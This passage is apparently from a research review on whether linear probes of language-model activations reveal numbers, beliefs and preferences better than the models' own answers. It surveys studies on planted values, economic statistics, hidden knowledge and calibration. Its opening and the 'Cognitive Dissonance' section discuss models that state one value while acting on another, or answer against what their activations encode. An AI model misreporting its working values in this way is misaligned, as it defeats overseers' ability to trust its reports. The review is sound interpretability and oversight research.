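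The secrets are categories, however, and recovering a category differs from recovering an amount. An auditor who answers "female" is right or wrong, and a coin toss would be right half the time. An estimated weight of 60 when the truth is 80 is partly right. Estimates might also be wrong in a consistent way, for example if the auditor halves every weight, and a test with categorical secrets could not detect that error. A model can also hide a quantity without denying anything, by stating 50 when it acts on 80. To test for this, researchers could train a model to choose by one set of weights and state another, then score how close each method comes to the weights the model uses to choose.

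### How planted values may differ from ordinary ones

Plunkett and colleagues planted weights that combine in a simple sum, as their regression assumes. A model's ordinary preferences might include a price limit that no amount of space can offset, and the regression's weights would then misdescribe them. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) fits a similar regression to choices without planted weights, so it treats the result as a reconstruction, not as ground truth.

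Planted values may also be stored in an unusual way. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after training on a single narrow subject. The change in activations revealed the subject even when the models were processing unrelated text. An automated investigator with access to this change was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than one that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace.

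This suggests that planted values are too easy to find inside a model, but they can also be too hard to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the *Pando* models by a method that did less damage to their general abilities. One tool for reading internal states improved most in the models whose general abilities recovered most. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same habits by seven training methods and kept each habit roughly equal in strength across methods, but the habits still varied greatly in how easy they were to detect inside the model. A habit was often hardest to detect when the researchers had mixed the examples into the model's original training, which is closer to how a model would acquire a habit naturally.

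A regression on choices does not depend on how the model stores a value, but it needs that value to be reasonably stable. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) found in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that narrow training often damaged this stability. They asked each model 175 clear questions 20 times and counted how many incompatible positions it took on each, where an even split between two positions counts as 2. Leading models averaged 1.06. Narrow training multiplied the count by about 1.1 to 2.3. One model trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Weights fitted to such a model's choices could be an average that none of its answers reflects. However, none of these models had planted weights, and mixing in ordinary data restored consistency in the two cases where Graham and colleagues tried it.

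Planting a value through instructions avoids this damage. Before using a test to compare versions of OpenAI's o3, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) checked it on models told to favour one authority above all others. This is a sensible minimum, because a test that misses an explicit instruction is unlikely to detect anything subtler. But an instructed value may be shallow. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, including that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. When the facts came from a prompt, the model used them but often abandoned them when challenged, and its internal states still distinguished them from facts it had already learned.

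Facts planted by training on many invented documents lasted much better. They affected rough estimates of related quantities, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Slocum and colleagues scored only whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, so the test does not show whether the estimates implied the planted 450°F or a temperature between that and the true one.

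Planted facts that were plausible often resembled real knowledge inside the model, while those that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were fragile and looked different. Preferences planted with random weights may have the same problem. A character who wants a small, noisy flat is useful in an experiment because nobody could guess that preference from common sense, but for the same reason the model may store it differently from a preference it learned in ordinary training.

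## Do a model's internal activations give a better estimate than its answers?

Most quantities of interest were never planted, and they are usually estimated from a model's output, which may be a written number, a choice or a token probability. A habit learned in training could distort all three at once. Researchers with access to the model can also use its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. To read them, they use a *probe*, a simple statistical model that predicts a quantity from the activations. A probe requires no assumption about how the model weighs gains against losses, and it gives a reading even when the model declines to answer. It is therefore a useful outside check on estimates recovered from behaviour, as long as the reading reflects something the model worked out.

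### Training a probe for a number

At the Bank of England, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, trained probes for economic statistics. They gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and recorded the activations at the last token in the 25th of its 32 layers. Each county gave a list of 4,096 numbers, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

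estimate = *c* + *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + …

Suppose the list had only two numbers, 1.5 and 2, and the probe had learned *c* = 4.2, *w*₁ = 0.8 and *w*₂ = −0.3. The estimate would be 4.2 + 1.2 − 0.6 = 4.8. If the probe predicts the base-10 logarithm of population, which is sensible because populations vary so widely, 4.8 corresponds to about 63,000 people.

Researchers find the weights from examples with known answers. With 4,096 weights and about 2,500 training counties, an ordinary regression could match every training county exactly and still be useless for others. Buckmann and colleagues used *ridge regression*, which minimises

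Σ(true value − estimate)² + λΣ*w*².

The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The probe is tested on counties it was not trained on. Neighbouring counties resemble each other, so a probe trained on half of Alabama could do well on the other half by identifying the state. Buckmann and colleagues therefore used grouped cross-validation. They split the states into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group. Researchers can also train a second probe on shuffled answers, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) does for numbers in a sequence. If the second probe predicts as well as the first, the first probe's accuracy is not evidence that the activations encode the quantity.

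Known answers are harder to find for other kinds of quantity. Researchers usually have to train a probability probe on actual outcomes, so it learns to predict what happened, which may not be what the model expected. A probe for an exchange rate would have to learn from planted weights or from the model's own choices. If it learned from the choices, it would largely reproduce the behavioural estimate it was meant to check.

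### Where the probe beats the written answer

Buckmann and colleagues compared the probe's estimates with the numbers that the model wrote, using the rank correlation of each with the official figures.

| Quantity | Probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population, US counties | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment rate, US counties | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Income per person, US counties | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days overdue, US counties | 0.71 | 0.41 |
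| Businesses per 100,000 people, US counties | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Total assets, US listed firms | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Price-to-book ratio, US listed firms | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The written answers were at least as good as the probe's estimates for common statistics, but far worse for obscure ones. The comparison favoured the written answers because it excluded absurd ones, such as an unemployment rate above 50%. The probe also did better within most of the large states on every statistic except population, so it had learned more than which states are rich.

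For many counties the model wrote the exact population. For the other statistics it often repeated a few values, as Dai and Wang's models did with confidence ratings, while the probe's estimates were spread out but never exact. Rounding explains some of the probe's lead only if the model gave some values far more often than others. A model that ranked the counties perfectly but used just five values, each equally often, would have a rank correlation of 0.98. If it used two values and gave 90% of counties the same one, the correlation could be at most 0.52.

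A probe on a model that answered directly was more accurate on most statistics than the answers of a reasoning model built from it. On samples of 500 counties or firms, the reasoning model, QwQ 32B, wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for the original model. Its answers were substantially better on the three county statistics where the original model did worst, but they were not consistently better overall.

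*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) found a larger gap on a simpler task. The paper tested seven open models on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. The models answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, but probes predicted the larger number correctly for 94% to 99% of pairs. Two of the models almost always chose the second number, whether or not it was larger.

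Those probes had been trained on the task, while the models had seen one example. When Yuchi and colleagues trained the models to answer, the models' average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%, which closed most of the gap. The activations evidently held usable information, but the original answers were a poor measure of what the models could do with it.

### Who does the work, the model or the probe?

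The main objection to probes is that they are trained on the true answers, so a probe may combine facts that the model never combines and add knowledge that the model does not use. Suppose the activations for a county record that it is rural, southern and far from a large city. A regression could learn from 2,500 examples how these features relate to overdue mortgages, and then give a good estimate even if the model had never formed one.

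Some of Buckmann and colleagues' results suggest that this happens. For most of the firm statistics, a probe did just as well when the prompt contained only the firm's name, so it cannot have been reading the answer to a question about a specific statistic, such as return on equity. For counties, naming the statistic in the prompt did help. Buckmann and colleagues also trained a small neural network on all the statistics but one and tested it on the one left out. The network usually did worse than the model's written answers, which suggests that the model has no common internal code for the number a prompt asks about.

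They then added the model's own written answers to the training data as rough labels for the missing statistic. The network now beat the written answers almost every time, by 7.2 points of correlation on average, even though it was trained on no true values for that statistic. This weakens the objection, but the network still learned from true values of the other statistics, and part of the gain may come from smoothing out errors across similar counties.

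Probes can also fail badly outside the range of their training data. When Buckmann and colleagues trained a probe on the populations of whole states and applied it to counties, its ranking was worse than random for the Llama models. Yuchi and colleagues found a milder failure. A probe trained on ordinary decimals explained only 56% of the variation in the size of numbers in scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation explained 34% for decimals. A probe trained on both explained over 99%. So the two notations did share an encoding of size, as Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity requires, but training on one notation was not enough to recover it. On numbers in real scientific papers, the best probe explained 51% of the variation.

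*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tests this objection by giving a similar regression the information in the prompt instead of the activations, in games where a model has to infer hidden facts about its opponent. The regression on the prompt was nearly as accurate as the probe only for the opponent's strategy, which can be estimated largely by counting past moves. It was near chance for the opponent's type and for the game's Nash equilibrium, the set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. The model must have done much of the inference for those two, because a linear probe could not have done it from the raw information. The probes were also more accurate than the model's stated beliefs.

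### Three kinds of disagreement

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J at a time when some researchers took the gap between probes and answers as a sign that models lie. In one of its illustrations, a model asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a probability of 70%, while a probe gives that answer a 10% chance of being correct.

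They distinguished three ways in which a probe can outperform the answers:

- *Confabulation*: the model answers confidently and wrongly, and the probe is unsure.
- *Deception*: the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. They kept this word from earlier work and did not mean to imply any intention.
- *Heterogeneity*: the probe is better on some questions and the answers are better on others.

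Deception was common only on CREAK, a set of true and false claims. GPT-J's answers were right 50.4% of the time there and the probe was right 71.0% of the time, though the probe also made many errors there. On the other two sets of questions, the probe or the answer was uncertain in nearly all the disagreements, and much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration.

Liu and colleagues also averaged the probe's probability with the model's own. In four of six cases, this mixture was more accurate than the probe alone. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate, the probe 88.6% and the mixture 90.5%. The answers therefore contained information the probe had missed, which would be surprising if the probe measured the model's real opinion and the answers distorted it.

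Training made a difference here too. After GPT-2 XL was trained on correct answers, its own answers scored higher than the probe on the model before that training, by 6.9 points on the science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, but 1.7 points lower on the third dataset.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for hidden knowledge. It measures a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing right answers with wrong ones and counting the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the right answer higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations beats every score based on its token probabilities. On about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a given book, the activation-based score was higher by a relative 40% on average, with a lead of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one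 although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

### A misplaced threshold

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, examined where such information gets lost. They asked models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half were made invalid by one change in meaning, such as an added "not". Qwen3 0.6B answered YES to all of them. A probe tested on logical structures it had not seen in training separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

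Villuri and colleagues then calculated the log-odds of YES over NO from the model's token probabilities, without a probe, and got an AUROC of 0.887. The model assigned higher odds of YES to the valid conclusions, but its odds were so high throughout that YES was always the more likely answer. On average, the log-odds were 4.6 standard deviations above zero. When they raised the threshold for YES from zero to 2.93, which requires about a 95% probability of YES against NO, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect, mainly by bringing the average log-odds back to zero.

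| | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the log-odds | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy after moving the line | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The probe's lead over the log-odds shrinks from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the largest. Smolin and Wilder saw something similar by looking only at behaviour. Their weaker models' decisions followed one underlying number, but with a threshold that depended on the wording. In such a case, varying the stakes or reading token probabilities could recover most of what the probe finds.

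The controls show that a probe can easily score well without detecting whether a conclusion follows from its premises. A probe given only the conclusions still had an AUROC of 0.817, because altered sentences tend to sound less plausible. On conclusions altered by swapping who did what to whom, this probe fell to 0.592 while the one with the premises kept 0.915, so the models were checking the conclusions against the premises to some extent. Another test removed plausibility altogether by describing an ant following directions on a grid and asking whether it ended at a given point. The probe scored barely above chance on long paths (0.581). On short ones it reached 0.704, compared with 0.587 for the log-odds.

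When the models had to write conclusions themselves, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe of the models' activations. Small models often fail by writing fragments, which are easy to spot from the text alone.

### How much is left after fair comparisons

Other controls published in 2026 support the same conclusion for current open models. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the confidence visible in a model's output removed an average of 60.3% of the probe's signal across 14 models. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a stronger baseline from the prompt, the text of the answer, token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. Adding activations raised the AUROC for detecting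 errors by about 0.004 when models had to recall the codes of security weaknesses, and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the multiple-choice gain was 0.060 before the baseline included the full text of its response. The recall task left little room for improvement because the code Qwen wrote was enough to predict errors with an AUROC of 0.98.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reversed the conclusion of its earlier version. The earlier version averaged the difference in activations between right and wrong answers over 50 questions, then picked the answer whose activations lay furthest in the direction of that average. On a set of school science questions, this raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy from 48% to 80%. But the 48% came from *cloze scoring*, which takes the answer whose text is most probable after the question. Cloze scoring never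 shows the model the options together, and it penalises correct answers that are worded unusually.

The October 2026 version has a new title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. It covers 12 models and adds baselines that show the model lettered options and score each option by the probability of its letter. The direction still beat cloze scoring in 34 of 36 comparisons, but it lost to the best lettered baseline in all 36. TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, was the exception to the general finding. Anyone citing the paper should check which version they have, because Armstrong and colleagues first presented the gap as knowledge that is not reflected in the output.

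These controls concern whether an answer is right, and *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect activations to help little with that. Adding activations to features of the prompt improved predictions of correctness by about three percentage points or less. A model's decision to refuse must have some internal cause, but correctness depends on how an answer relates to the world, and the model need not represent that relation. By the same reasoning, a number that determines a model's bets should be somewhere in its activations, even if the true probability is not.

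Nobody has yet run the equivalent controls on Buckmann and colleagues' statistics. They compared the probe with the number the model wrote, not with the probabilities it gave to other numbers. If a model gives 4% a probability of 0.6 and 7% a probability of 0.4, it may write 4% for every such county, but the probability-weighted average, 5.2%, also takes the 7% into account. A baseline that used these averages, rescaled with the same training counties, might close part of the gap with the probe.

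The best evidence on the other side concerns probabilities. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that probes on a forecasting model recovered well-calibrated confidence that the model's stated probabilities distorted. The signal was present by the last token of the prompt, and the forecast was largely settled before the model began to reason. This timing is hard to explain as an artefact of calibration, but the good calibration itself is weaker evidence, because a probe trained on outcomes learns the right scale from them. If a model states 90% whenever it is right 70% of the time, a table of past results would correct it equally well. To show that activations give a better estimate, the probe must also separate correct forecasts from incorrect ones better than the stated probabilities do.

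### Asking can change what the probe reads

A researcher comparing a probe's reading with a model's stated number must decide when to take the reading. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models held ten-turn conversations with a simulated user and rated each state from 0 to 9 at every turn. The researchers took one probe reading before each rating question and another after it.

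Asking for a rating moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, more than nearly all the ordinary variation between readings. A question unrelated to feelings moved it about as much, so the shift seems to come from being asked a question rather than from thinking about the state. The rating explained 2.0% of the variance in the earlier reading and 13.6% in the later one (correlations of about 0.14 and 0.37). Both figures overstate the overall association because they include only the combinations of model and state with a significant positive association.

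The shift alone would not make the ratings useless, because moving every score by exactly 3.1 standard deviations would leave their order and the correlation unchanged. The low figure for the earlier reading is a more serious problem, because the question was meant to measure the model's state at that point. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the higher figure afterwards may be inflated, because the activations are by then already producing the rating and the probe may partly be detecting the number itself.

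The ratings did depend on the activations. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations along a probe's direction, the rating changed as expected. But a rating was often tied more closely to the probe for a different state than to its own, and it was nearly as strongly related to the model's rating of the user. The link between the rating and the earlier reading was no stronger in larger models.

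The experiment covers only small models, affective states and a single wording, with no reasoning before the rating. The results may differ for a probability or a population, because a model probably does not compute a county's unemployment rate until the prompt mentions it. Reading the activations before the question would prevent the question from affecting them, but for many quantities they might not contain an estimate yet. In Buckmann and colleagues' data, probes for county statistics worked better once the prompt had named the statistic.
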